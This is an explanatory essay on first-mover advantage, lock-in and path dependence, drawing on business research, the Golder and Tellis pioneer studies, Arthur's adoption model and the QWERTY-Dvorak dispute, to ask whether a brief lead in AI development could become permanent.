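# First-mover advantage, standards lock-in and whether a brief AI lead becomes permanent

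## How an early lead can last and how it can fade

First-mover advantage is the profit, market share or capability that a firm or country gains from being first rather than from being better. The first firm to sell in a new product category is the pioneer, and later entrants are followers. In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants mostly told companies to be pioneers, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026). They reasoned that a pioneer would build market share and keep its customers while everyone else had to catch up. Some pioneers have done this for decades. Others opened a market and then lost it to a follower, and many went out of business so early that few people remember them.

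*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes two views of what follows from an early lead in artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any job a person can do. On the first view, rivals invest and imitate as they did with earlier technologies, and the main uncertainty is how fast they catch up. On the second, AI is different enough that the leader could stay ahead permanently. The main reason to take the second view seriously is that AI systems can work on AI, so a company with better systems might use them to build the next ones sooner. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop.

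Anthropic, a leading AI developer, told investors in a 2023 pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. No country had gained a lead like that by the spring of 2026. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported from that year's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that the best US and Chinese models had traded first place several times since early 2025. In March 2026 the US model was 2.7% ahead. A small gap is compatible with either a lasting or a fading lead, though. The outcome depends on whether the mechanism behind the gap tends to widen or narrow it.

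### Four sources of advantage

In *First Movers Advantages* (1988), the business scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery reviewed the theory and evidence and identified three sources of first-mover advantage: technological leadership, preemption of scarce assets, and the costs buyers face in switching. *Entry-timing strategies* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013) calls this the most widely accepted classification. In *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998), Lieberman and Montgomery discussed network effects at more length, and they now count these as a fourth source.

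Technological leadership means knowing how to do something that rivals cannot yet do, or cannot do as cheaply. Patents and secrecy can protect it. Learning by doing can too, because costs fall or quality rises with accumulated production or use, and the firm that started earlier has had more practice. Surveys of American industry found that learning and lead time usually protect a firm better than patents do. Samsung, for example, was the first to sell successive generations of a type of memory chip, charged high prices while it had little competition, and spent the profits on getting to the next generation first.

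Preemption means taking scarce assets before rivals can, as when the first supermarket chain in a town buys the best sites. Raw materials, chips and skilled staff can also be preempted, although staff can leave. In the encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* (2010), Lieberman says that preemption is appealing in theory but seldom gives a large advantage in practice. A possible exception is a place in customers' minds. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study of discount grocers in Trondheim, Norway, where the earlier chains kept an advantage even though the stores were much the same.

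A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time, data or skill by moving to a rival. Airlines create one deliberately through frequent-flyer programmes, since passengers who switch airlines stop adding to the points they have already earned. Uncertainty strengthens the effect, because buyers who cannot judge a rival's product before paying for it have a reason to stay with one that works. Users are locked in when they would lose more than they gain by leaving.

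A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or make things for it. A messaging service that all of someone's friends use is worth more to that person than a slightly better one that none of them use. Network effects are one source of what economists call increasing returns to adoption, where each adoption makes the next one more attractive. They are therefore also a source of path dependence, where the order of early events helps decide the outcome.

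Network effects do not always favour the first company in a market. The 2012 chapter cites a study of 45 office products and consumer durables in which pioneers survived for less time on average where network effects were stronger, although large pioneers and those with radical or technologically intense products did better. Compatibility matters a lot. CBS had an early colour television system, but existing black-and-white sets could not receive its colour broadcasts, and its colour sets could not receive existing programmes. The existing network of sets and programmes therefore put CBS at a disadvantage, and colour television took off only when RCA introduced a compatible system.

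Whether an advantage lies within the leading firm or with its customers seems especially important for how long a lead lasts. A rival can gain technical knowledge by hiring the people at the leading firm who have it. Switching costs, network effects and familiarity lie with the customers, as Lieberman and Montgomery pointed out in 1998. A rival that has copied the whole product still has to persuade those customers to move.

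### What wears a lead down

In their original article, Lieberman and Montgomery also listed four disadvantages of going first: followers free-ride on the pioneer's investments, they enter after much of the uncertainty has gone, technology or customer needs shift, and the established firm has trouble adapting.

Followers can free ride because a leader's knowledge spreads to them through publication, imitation, hiring or theft, a process called diffusion. Lieberman and Montgomery report that the economist Edwin Mansfield estimated that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and that they duplicated 60% of patented innovations within four years. Mansfield also found that details of new products and processes tended to leak within about a year. Learning by doing does not always keep followers out either. Lieberman found that late entrants got into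 39 chemical processing industries despite strong learning curves, because the process technology had spread.

Even a follower that copies nothing can learn by watching the pioneer. The pioneer has to guess which design will work and what customers want, and it bears the cost of wrong guesses. Once an industry has settled on a design that suits most buyers, a follower can start with that design.

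Shifts in technology threaten a leader differently, because a rival can make the leader's product matter less without imitating it. Digital Equipment Corporation was a very successful pioneer of the minicomputer, a machine smaller than a mainframe, but it failed when personal computers arrived. A change in customer needs can do the same. Docutel made the original automatic teller machines, but lost its market to computer systems when banks came to need electronic funds transfer.

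Leaders could survive either kind of shift if they adapted quickly, but often they don't, a problem known as incumbent inertia. A leader may have sunk its money in the old equipment. It may also hold back an improved product because it would take sales from the current one, whereas a new entrant has no current product to protect.

These forces probably act faster than they used to. A study of 46 major product innovations found that competitors took almost 33 years on average to enter the market at the start of the twentieth century, but only 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986. Fast technical change hurts pioneers because later entrants can build on newer technology while pioneers are tied to the old. Fosfuri and colleagues regard this as one of the few patterns on which several studies agree. For instance, the first European operators of second-generation mobile networks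 lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

It is unclear whether AI belongs with these cases. It changes very fast, which should favour followers, judging by this record. But in the mobile case the new technology was available to everyone. If a leader's own AI produces the next generation of AI, rapid change might favour the leader instead.

### Leads that shrink, hold or grow

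A lead can decay, persist at a constant size, or grow. A simple equation covers all of these. Write g for the gap between leader and follower, and suppose that the gap changes at a rate proportional to itself:

dg/dt = λg, which gives g(t) = g(0) × e^(λt)

If λ is negative, the gap halves every ln 2 / |λ| years. With λ = −0.14, a value Sytsma uses for illustration, the half-life is 0.693 / 0.14, or about five years. If λ is zero, the gap stays constant. If λ is positive, the gap grows, and with λ = +0.14 it doubles about every five years.

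Sytsma measures gaps in logarithms, so that g describes a ratio between the two sides. Suppose the leader's technology starts out twice as productive as the follower's. At a decay rate of 0.14 the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.4 after five years and 1.2 after ten. At a growth rate of 0.14 it rises to about 4 after five years and nearly 17 after ten. The starting lead is identical in both cases, so its size alone says very little about where things end up. (The growing case can't continue like this forever. If catching up gets easier as the gap widens, the gap levels off at some very large but finite size.)

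An exact λ of zero would be a coincidence, so a lead that holds steady for years probably needs another explanation. The likeliest is that the leader keeps adding to the gap about as fast as diffusion takes away from it. In the equation this means adding a constant push, a:

dg/dt = a − 0.14g

The gap then settles at a / 0.14 and stays there as long as the push continues. If the leader stops, the gap halves every five years. Samsung's reinvestment looks like this kind of push. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a lead needs this much upkeep or sustains itself.

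People usually state an AI lead as a lag, the time a follower takes to reach a level of capability after the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) has reached it. A constant lag means a constant gap in capability only if progress is steady. If capability doubles every six months, a leader six months ahead is ahead by a factor of two. If the doubling time falls to one month and the lag stays at six months, the factor is 64.

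### Market dominance, political power and permanence

Discussions of AI leads often slide from market power to state power. A firm with 90% of a market can raise prices and choose technical standards, but it cannot levy taxes or command an army. It therefore helps to distinguish two terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead large enough for complete world domination. Sytsma introduces "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback enlarges until the follower can no longer restore the balance, and distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the political intent to do so.

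In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the danger of a Chinese lead. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model is supposed to become military domination, and why the argument leaves out energy, manufacturing, minerals, alliances and logistics. These are fair questions, because evidence from product markets can show how a firm keeps its customers but not whether a country with better AI could coerce one with more factories. The claim that AI will become powerful enough to outweigh the factories needs a separate argument.

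A long lead is not necessarily permanent. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of business units by William Boulding and Markus Christen, who found that pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Someone studying those markets in year ten could easily have thought the advantage was permanent. But a temporary lead can have permanent effects if its holder uses it to do something that followers cannot undo. For AI, this may matter more than whether the lead itself lasts forever.

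### Why a pioneer's success does not show that timing caused it

A company with unusually good engineers is more likely to enter a market first, and might have done just as well by entering second. A firm can also succeed by luck, if it happens to pick the design that customers turn out to want. Causation can also run both ways, as with Samsung, whose technical strength let it enter early and whose profits from early entry paid for more technical strength.

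Lieberman and Montgomery originally speculated that pioneers might simply be stronger firms. The direct evidence on this is mixed. A later study of 171 entrants found that pioneers had different skills from followers but resources of about the same overall quality. Another study found that pioneers still had larger market shares after accounting for unobserved differences between firms. So prior strength probably doesn't fully explain pioneers' advantage, at least in market share.

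Whether researchers find a first-mover advantage depends heavily on how they test for one. Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon examined 90 tests from 22 published studies for the effect of four choices of method: using market share as the measure of success, picking industries where an advantage was likely, ignoring differences in firms' abilities, and leaving out firms that had not survived. They estimated that a test had an 8% chance of finding that pioneers did better if it made none of these choices, and a 99% chance if it made all four. Using market share had an especially strong effect, while leaving out non-survivors had no significant effect on its own.

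In 2023, Kubilay Cirik and Richard Makadok proposed comparing a pioneer with the same firm had it not pioneered, according to UCLA Anderson Review. That comparison would show whether pioneering helped, but nobody can observe the second firm, so researchers have to estimate how it would have done. The same difficulty applies to AI developers. A company that leads because it has more computing power and better researchers may keep leading for as long as it has them, even if it gained nothing from being first.

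## Fifty product categories: how often pioneers stayed ahead

By the late 1980s there was a lot of evidence that pioneers kept large market shares. Most of it came from the PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies) database, in which someone at each business described it as one of the pioneers, an early follower or a late entrant. In consumer goods, pioneers had an average market share of 29%, early followers 17% and late entrants 12%. The pattern in industrial goods was similar. About 70% of market leaders were pioneers, and almost half of pioneers were market leaders.

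A second database, ASSESSOR, covered consumer brands. Glen Urban and colleagues used it in 1986 to estimate that the second brand to enter a market would get 71% of the pioneer's share and the third 58%. In a market with three brands, the pioneer's share is then 1 / (1 + 0.71 + 0.58), or about 44%, leaving 31% for the second brand and 25% for the third. Urban's team knew of no pioneer in these categories that had failed. The marketing scholars Gerard Tellis and Peter Golder are two of the main critics of this evidence, but their *First to Market, First to Fail* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1996) described the close agreement between separate databases as impressive.

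The PIMS figures did not isolate the effect of timing, though. William Robinson and Claes Fornell, who produced the consumer goods figures, also controlled for product quality, price, advertising and several other variables. The remaining effect of pioneering on market share was negative and not statistically significant. Going first may still have helped some pioneers by allowing them to build a better product.

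### Three faults in the surveys

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, argued that both databases probably exaggerated how well pioneers do. The most obvious fault was survivor bias. The databases covered only businesses that still existed, so the average share they gave for "pioneers" was the average for pioneers that had survived.

Another fault was relying on one person at each firm to say when it had entered the market, sometimes decades later. New employees may not know, and people at a dominant company may well assume it came first. In PIMS, 52% of businesses called themselves pioneers, including several competitors in the same product category.

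The wording of the PIMS question made this worse, because "one of the pioneers" is a much looser description than the first business to sell. Golder and Tellis use mainframe computers to explain the difference. Many organisations did the early research, and a team at the University of Pennsylvania built the first working machine, ENIAC. Remington Rand made the first sale in 1951, when it sold a Univac to the US Census Bureau. IBM made its first sale in 1953, to the government laboratory at Los Alamos, and dominated the market by 1955.

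Someone at IBM could honestly have answered the PIMS survey by calling the company one of the pioneers, and its success would have counted as evidence of a first-mover advantage. Under Golder and Tellis's definition, only Remington Rand was the pioneer, and it lost the market within about four years. IBM fits their definition of an early leader, the firm with the largest share during a market's early growth.

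### What the old records showed

To find out who had come first, Golder and Tellis read what people wrote when each market was new. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books, preferred writers with no stake in the matter, and looked for a second source to confirm each point. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as a pioneer in restaurant franchising and the greatest success among restaurant chains, though most people today would guess McDonald's.

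The study covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Golder and Tellis could not identify a pioneer in 14 of the categories, such as soap and flour, because they are so old. Their main statistics cover the other 36. Of these, 17 were fairly recent consumer goods, 12 came from a magazine's list of long-lasting market leaders, and 7 had a famous supposed pioneer, such as Xerox or Polaroid. If anything, this selection should have favoured pioneers. A pioneer counted as a failure if it no longer sold anything in the category under its original brand name.

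| | Pioneers, all 36 categories | Early leaders, all 36 categories | Pioneers, 16 categories begun after the Second World War | Early leaders, same 16 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% | 44% | 6% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% | 7% | 20% |
| Market leader at the time of the study | 11% | 53% | 6% | 44% |

The average market share of 10% counts the 17 failed pioneers as zero. The 19 survivors averaged 19%, which brings the average across all 36 to 10%. Leaving out the failures therefore explains about half of the gap between 10% and the roughly 30% in the older databases. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to surveys that misidentified the pioneer.

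Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or 5 years after it in the postwar categories. Their average market share was 28%, almost the same as the 29% that PIMS gave for pioneers, so Golder and Tellis suspected that the surveys had mistaken early leaders for pioneers. Pampers has a reputation as the first disposable nappy, but Chux had been on sale for 11 years when Pampers arrived in 1961. Apple has a similar reputation in personal computers, but another company, MITS, was earlier.

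Pioneers start out as market leaders because they have no competitors. In the postwar categories, they led for a median of only five years, often while sales were still small. Pioneers failed more often in durable goods (67%) than in nondurable goods (28%), which Golder and Tellis attribute to faster technological change in durables.

Only four of the pioneers still led: Crisco in vegetable shortening, Coca-Cola in cola, RCA in colour television and Bell in telephones. Golder and Tellis accept only Crisco as having clearly succeeded because it went first. That seems too strict. For instance, they discount Bell because it came to dominate only after settling a patent dispute with Western Union, but patents are a standard way for a pioneer to protect its lead.

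### Why early leaders look so good

A firm can't choose to be an early leader the way it can choose to enter a market first. Golder and Tellis identified early leaders by their success in the growth phase, so it isn't surprising that many were still successful later. A fair test of waiting would include every firm that entered after the pioneer, including forgotten ones. The study gives no failure rate for that group.

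As a rough comparison, about 500 brands in 50 categories is an average of ten per category, so a brand picked at random would have had roughly a 10% chance of being the leader. Pioneers led in 11% of categories, so on this measure going first made very little difference. If the records missed many small followers, a random brand's chance was below 10%, and pioneers may have had a modest advantage.

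The same problem affects the explanation Tellis and Golder gave in MIT Sloan Management Review for why some companies lead for so long. They credited vision, persistence, commitment, innovation and the use of existing assets. Some of this is plausible. Gillette, for example, kept its lead in safety razors by bringing out new ones even when they took sales from its older brands. But it is hard to know how many failed companies had just as much vision and persistence.

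### Who counts as the pioneer

Lieberman and Montgomery object to how Golder and Tellis classified Xerox. Golder and Tellis treat office copiers as one category. In that category, 3M's Thermofax was first in 1950, and Xerox followed in 1959, when around 30 manufacturers were already making copying machines. Lieberman and Montgomery regard plain-paper copying as a new market, which would make Xerox its pioneer.

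Golder and Tellis reasonably reply to such objections that if researchers can always draw a narrower category, they can make any successful company the pioneer of something, and no evidence could count against pioneer advantage. But broad categories can make a small or primitive forerunner the pioneer of a market it hardly touched. The study's pioneer of light beer, for example, is Trommer's Red Letter, a local Brooklyn beer that came out 14 years before Miller Lite.

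The dispute over Xerox has little effect on the overall result. Reclassifying it as a pioneer would raise the number of pioneers that still led from 4 to 5 out of 36, or from 11% to 14%. Getting close to the PIMS figure of almost half would take many such changes.

### Pioneers against ordinary followers

A later study compared pioneers with the firms that entered soon after them, which Golder and Tellis had not done. It used the Thomas Register, an annual buying guide to American manufacturers, to follow 167 pioneers and 267 early followers in markets for industrial goods. After ten years, 66% of the pioneers had survived, compared with 48% of the early followers.

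Part of this difference came from the period when the pioneer had no competitors. The gap in ten-year survival fell from 18 percentage points to 7 when measured from the year the first follower arrived. Followers had the best chances if they entered about two years after the pioneer, and their chances got worse with further delay.

These results may not carry over to radically new products. The Register's categories are narrow (it lists aircraft lights, airport lights and aisle lights separately), so many of its pioneers were probably extending familiar products. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, looked at incremental and really new products separately. Pioneers survived more often than early followers in incremental products, but not in really new ones. The study included only 55 pioneers of really new products, so it could have missed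 a small advantage.

Pioneers can be more likely to survive than followers even when followers end up leading most markets, because there is usually one pioneer and many followers. Suppose a pioneer has a 20% chance of ending up as the leader and each of nine followers has about a 9% chance. The pioneer is then more than twice as likely to lead as any particular follower, but there is still an 80% chance that one of the followers will lead. The first comparison matters more to a company deciding when to enter, while the second matters more to someone predicting whether today's first company will still lead in 20 years.

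*Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage* (VanderWerf and Mahon, 1997) found that survivor bias from leaving out failed firms had little effect on results. That seems to conflict with Golder and Tellis, but the two studies measured different things. Leaving out failures inflates the average market share of both pioneers and followers. If followers fail at least as often as pioneers, the comparison between them need not be biased towards pioneers.

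The same review found an advantage more often in tests that used market share. Boulding and Christen's *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (2003) suggests one reason why an advantage in market share may not bring one in profit. Pioneers had an advantage with customers, but on average their cost disadvantage was larger and eventually outweighed it. A company can therefore keep its market share for a long time without making much profit from it.

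### The leading brands of 1923

People who believe in lasting leads often cite a 1983 *Advertising Age* article. It compared the leading brands in 25 product categories in 1923 with the leaders 60 years later. Nineteen of the 25 original leaders were still first, and the other six were still in the top five.

This evidence is about leaders, most of which were not pioneers. Kellogg began selling cereal 43 years after Granula, and Gillette entered the safety razor market 27 years after Star. Golder and Tellis could identify the pioneer in 12 of the 25 categories, and it was still the leader in only one of them, vegetable shortening.

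The 25 categories were not typical either. Golder later compared the 1923 leaders in all 100 categories behind the article with market shares in 1997 (Bronnenberg and Dubé, 2016, *The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences*). Only 23% still led, although nearly half were in the top five. The original list concentrated on food, where leads seem to last unusually long.

The two results imply very different rates of decay. If leaders lose their position at a constant rate, 19 out of 25 still leading after 60 years implies that half would lose the lead within about 150 years. With 23% still leading after 74 years, half would lose it within about 35 years, which is a long time but far from permanent.

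Golder, Julie Irwin and Debanjan Mitra later studied market leaders in 125 categories between 1921 and 2010. Half of the leading brands lost their position within 12 to 52 years, depending on the period and the type of product, according to an Advertising Research Foundation summary. Brands that lost the lead almost never regained it. Leadership looks much more secure over short periods. Tuck School of Business' *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb* reports that 95% of leading brands keep their lead from one year to the next. If that rate stayed constant, half of them would lose it in 13 or 14 years.

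The strongest evidence that early entry can have lasting effects comes from American groceries. Many brands spread slowly from city to city in the late nineteenth century, so a brand arrived early in some places and late in others. Bart Bronnenberg, Sanjay Dhar and Jean-Pierre Dubé used this to compare brands across 50 local markets. In all six categories they studied, the order in which the surviving brands had entered a city, often a century earlier, predicted how they ranked there in the 1990s. A brand's market share was also, on average, 20 percentage points higher in the city where it started than in markets more than 2,500 miles away.

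This method avoids much of the problem that pioneers may be better firms, because it compares the same brands in different places. It assumes that companies didn't go first to the cities where they would have done best anyway. The evidence also comes from products such as ground coffee, which change slowly and which people buy out of habit.

### When technology and the market both change fast

Groceries and durable goods change at different rates, which may explain much of the mixed record. Suarez and Lanzolla (2007) argue in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* that whether a first mover keeps its advantage depends partly on how fast the technology changes and how fast the market grows. The business news site Zawya (2005) carried an earlier version of the argument for managers, with four cases.

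| | Market grows slowly | Market grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Technology changes slowly | Best conditions for a lasting lead (Hoover vacuum cleaners) | A short lead is likely, and a lasting one is possible for a firm with strong resources (Sony's Walkman) |
| Technology changes fast | Even a short lead is very unlikely, and a lasting one takes a lot of money (no example given) | First movers are highly vulnerable (Netscape's web browser) |

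Hoover sold the first commercial upright vacuum cleaner in 1908, and by 1930 fewer than 5% of households had bought one. The company had more than 20 years to improve its product and find customers before the market became large. The technology also changed slowly, so later entrants had trouble offering anything clearly better.

The Walkman is a less convincing example. Sony still had about 48% of the market ten years after launching it in 1979, but Golder and Tellis found that Panasonic had sold a personal stereo in 1970. Sony was therefore a follower by their definitions, and its success is better evidence of the value of strong design and marketing than of being first.

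Fast market growth can hurt a first mover even if its technology stays current. Suppose a pioneer has a million users who would find it hard to leave. If the market grows to ten million, the other nine million have no such tie, and the pioneer may not be able to serve them all. A follower can then grow large without taking any of the pioneer's customers.

Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016), in *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*, tested the argument on 65 mobile phone operators in 19 European countries between 1998 and 2008. The industry suited the test because entry dates were clear and the arrival of third-generation networks affected every operator. The new technology reduced first movers' advantages. Fast market growth also reduced their advantage in market share but had no clear effect on their advantage in profitability.

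In 1999 the first movers' average operating margin, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, was 33 percentage points higher than followers'. By 2008 it was still 11 points higher, and the gap had shrunk mostly because followers had become more profitable. The first movers' lead in market share narrowed more slowly. Leads in this industry therefore eroded over about a decade of rapid change, whereas Netscape's collapsed.

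AI products belong in the fast-changing corner of the table, which suggests that being first to offer one is not enough to keep a company ahead. But part of the argument may not fit AI, because Suarez and Lanzolla concentrate on technological leadership, preemption and switching costs rather than network effects. Network effects could draw new users to the largest service even in a fast-growing market, so growth would not necessarily help followers.

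## The QWERTY keyboard and the dispute over path dependence

Network effects can draw new users to a design as well as to a company. The best-known example is QWERTY, the standard letter layout on English-language keyboards. It dates from the early 1870s and has outlasted the typewriter it was designed for. Since the 1980s, economists have disagreed about whether it survived because it works well enough or because typists and manufacturers got stuck with it.

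### How the layout arose and spread

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Each key swung up a metal bar, called a typebar, which struck the underside of the paper. Neighbouring typebars tended to jam when a typist used them in quick succession. The typist couldn't see the printing point, so a jammed machine might print the same letter repeatedly before anyone noticed.

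Sholes started with the keys in alphabetical order. He and his financial backer, James Densmore, tried other arrangements and had an early form of QWERTY by late 1872. The following year, Densmore arranged for the gunmaker E. Remington and Sons to manufacture the machine, and Remington's mechanics made the last few changes to the layout.

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made QWERTY famous among economists. David, an economic historian, pointed out how small the layout's early lead was. The typewriter cost $125 and came out during a depression. By 1878 the business was close to bankruptcy, and at the start of the 1880s the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines.

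Competitors soon brought out other mechanisms, some of which had no typebars to jam. The Hammond and Blickensderfer typewriters had the Ideal keyboard. The ten letters in its home row, DHIATENSOR, can spell more than 70% of English words. But by the mid-1890s the industry was quickly settling on QWERTY, just as better engineering was removing the original reason for that layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

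### David's explanation

David attributed the timing to touch typing, typing without looking at the keys. It appeared in the late 1880s, and its developers used QWERTY from the start. David thought three features of the resulting system led to lock-in.

One was technical interrelatedness, meaning that a keyboard is much more useful with a typist who has memorised its layout. Businesses bought most of the typewriters, but the skill belonged to the typists. Businesses therefore had a reason to buy the layout most typists knew, and typists had a reason to learn the layout most businesses owned.

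David also pointed to economies of scale, meaning savings across the whole system of machines, typists and typing schools. Each new QWERTY machine made QWERTY training a little more valuable, as each newly trained typist did for the machines. The cost of using QWERTY therefore fell relative to other layouts as it spread.

The last feature was quasi-irreversible investment. Retraining a touch typist was expensive, but manufacturers could change the letters on their keys cheaply, and new mechanisms were making this cheaper still, so manufacturers adapted to typists. Railways have the same three features, according to the economic history encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*. New lines have nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred another.

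None of this made QWERTY's success inevitable. David compared the process to drawing balls from an urn and returning each one along with another of the same colour. If the feedback is strong enough, one colour eventually fills almost the whole urn, and the early draws strongly influence which one.

David separately claimed that competition had led the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence came from a rival layout that August Dvorak and William Dealey had designed in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments had shown that typists retrained on it would repay the cost of their training within ten days of returning to full-time work.

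### Arthur's model of adoption

David drew on the work of the economist Brian Arthur, who had modelled how small early events could decide a contest between technologies. Arthur first published the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). It took six years and 14 rewrites to reach a journal, according to IIASA, the research institute that published the first version.

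In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and each must choose technology A or technology B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also gains value r for every person who has already adopted it. For someone who prefers B, the two options are worth:

value of A = a + r × (users of A)

value of B = b + r × (users of B)

Here b is larger than a, and the difference b − a is the strength of the preference. This person gives up B and chooses A when:

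users of A − users of B > (b − a) / r

Suppose the preference is worth 10 and r is 0.5. The threshold is a lead of 10 / 0.5 = 20 users. If A has 60 users and B has 40, A's users add 30 to its value and B's users add 20, so a preference for B exactly offsets the difference of 10. With one more user of A, even people who prefer B choose A. People who prefer A already choose it, so everyone chooses A from then on and its lead keeps growing.

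Until one side gets that far ahead, everyone follows their own preference, so the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, as if by coin toss, and eventually passes 20 in one direction or the other. From a level start, this takes an average of 441 adopters, and each technology has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of five users raises A's chance to 62%, and a lead of ten to 74%. A small early lead therefore matters, but it is far from decisive until it grows close to the threshold.

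Merit still affects the odds of winning. If the people who prefer A feel twice as strongly, making their preference worth 20, B needs a lead above 40 to win them over. A's chance of winning from a level start then rises from 50% to 66%.

In this example neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur gave another example in which the worse technology can win. The first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B and so chooses A, as does everyone after. But B improves faster with use, and would have been the better choice once more than 30 people had adopted it.

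These results depend heavily on the assumptions, the most important being that nobody owns either technology. A forward-looking sponsor of B could pay people to choose it before A got too far ahead. In the worked example, a subsidy of just over 0.5 would keep people who prefer B from switching to A when A leads by 21. When A leads by 100, the subsidy would have to be more than 40.

Lock-in also requires the benefit of extra users to keep growing. If it stopped growing at 16 users, it could never be worth more than 8, which is less than a preference of 10, so nobody would switch and both technologies would survive. Arthur noted that technologies can share a market when their returns level off.

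Another assumption is that no better technology arrives later. But a newcomer may be good enough to outweigh the advantage the leader gets from its existing users, or compatible enough to serve those users too.

People in the model also consider only how many users each technology has now, not how many it will have. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) found that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. A technology might win because people expect it to. But if everyone knows B will be better once it is popular, and expects it to become popular, they may all choose B from the start.

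The keyboard fits some of these assumptions quite well. Manufacturers could copy QWERTY without paying for it, and typists learned a layout once and kept it. The keyboard fits the assumption about returns less well, because a typist gains little from the millionth compatible machine.

### The typing experiments

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged David's claim that QWERTY was the wrong choice. They found almost no evidence that Dvorak's layout was better.

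In a 1944 study, the Navy retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak layout, and they needed an average of 52 hours to regain their old speed, according to *The Dvorak Keyboard*. The Navy's report concluded that their skill improved eleven times as fast as that of typists on the standard keyboard. But Dvorak, then a Navy lieutenant commander, conducted the study and wrote the report while holding the patent on the layout.

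Liebowitz and Margolis also found that the Dvorak and QWERTY groups were not comparable and that the study measured their progress differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but for the QWERTY typists it averaged several tests at the start and several at the end, which makes any improvement look smaller.

In 1956 Earl Strong ran another test for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. According to Liebowitz and Margolis's *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day. They took more than 25 days to regain their old speed, about twice as many hours as the typists in the Navy study. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists, who improved faster.

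The Dvorak typists were also less accurate in both the one-minute and five-minute tests, as Galbraith and Kay (2025) report in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Strong advised the government not to switch. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, supporters of Dvorak object that Liebowitz and Margolis left out relevant facts about Strong. The test had only 20 typists, so it can't rule out a modest advantage for Dvorak, but it makes a very large one unlikely, at least for people who already know QWERTY.

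Ergonomic studies support the same conclusion. QWERTY gives the two hands unequal work and overuses the top row. But it often makes typists alternate between hands, which is faster than typing successive letters with the same hand. According to an article reprinted by the Independent Institute, ergonomists think this benefit outweighs the faults. Galbraith and Kay cite a calculation of finger movements in which Dvorak was slightly more efficient overall, though QWERTY did better on alternating hands.

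Galbraith and Kay also checked how often keyboard layouts alternate hands on the ten most common letter pairs in English and the five most common groups of three. QWERTY does so for six of the pairs and four of the groups, which they found was better than Dvorak and several other layouts. The test is narrow because it covers only 15 combinations and alternating hands is only one influence on speed.

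The evidence from beginners looks more favourable to Dvorak. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, schools in Tacoma, Washington, taught the layout to 2,700 high-school students in the 1930s, and they learned it in a third of the time that QWERTY took. Dvorak designed that programme too, but Time magazine reported a similar result from the University of Chicago's elementary school, where teachers said children learned twice as fast on his layout. Better teaching or enthusiasm for something new might explain part of these gains.

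Time also reported that only 1,000 Dvorak machines had been sold by then. A child who learned the Dvorak layout at school would have had trouble finding a job that used it. So QWERTY may have been the sensible choice for a beginner even if Dvorak was easier to learn.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), argued that economists were using one term for three different claims.

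First-degree path dependence means that early events shaped the outcome, but nobody is worse off as a result. Arthur's 1983 paper gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers settle by chance on one side of the road. They will probably stay on that side for good, but the other side would have been no better.

Second-degree path dependence occurs when people make a choice that turns out badly, but they could not have known that it would. Sholes designed QWERTY more than a decade before touch typing appeared. If another layout suits touch typing better, the original choice was unlucky but not unreasonable.

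Third-degree path dependence means people stay with a worse option although someone knows, or could find out, that a better one is feasible and worth its cost. Suppose switching to Dvorak would be worth $100 to a typist over a career but retraining costs $300. The typist should stay with QWERTY, even if Dvorak would have been the better choice at the start. If the gain is $400 instead, retraining is worthwhile, but an employer might refuse to pay for it because the typist could take the new skill to another job. If the typist can't afford it either, the typist will stay with QWERTY and miss a net gain of $100.

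Only third-degree path dependence involves an error that someone could correct. Showing such an error requires accounting for the cost of switching as well as identifying a better design. Many familiar examples show only that history matters or that people lack perfect foresight, and few economists would deny either point.

Liebowitz and Margolis classified David's claim about the Navy study as third-degree path dependence, since training that pays for itself in ten days would obviously be worth buying. They slightly overstated his claim by writing that typists recovered the cost ten days after training began, when David had counted from the typists' return to full-time work. David's version still implies that employers and typists were passing up a large gain.

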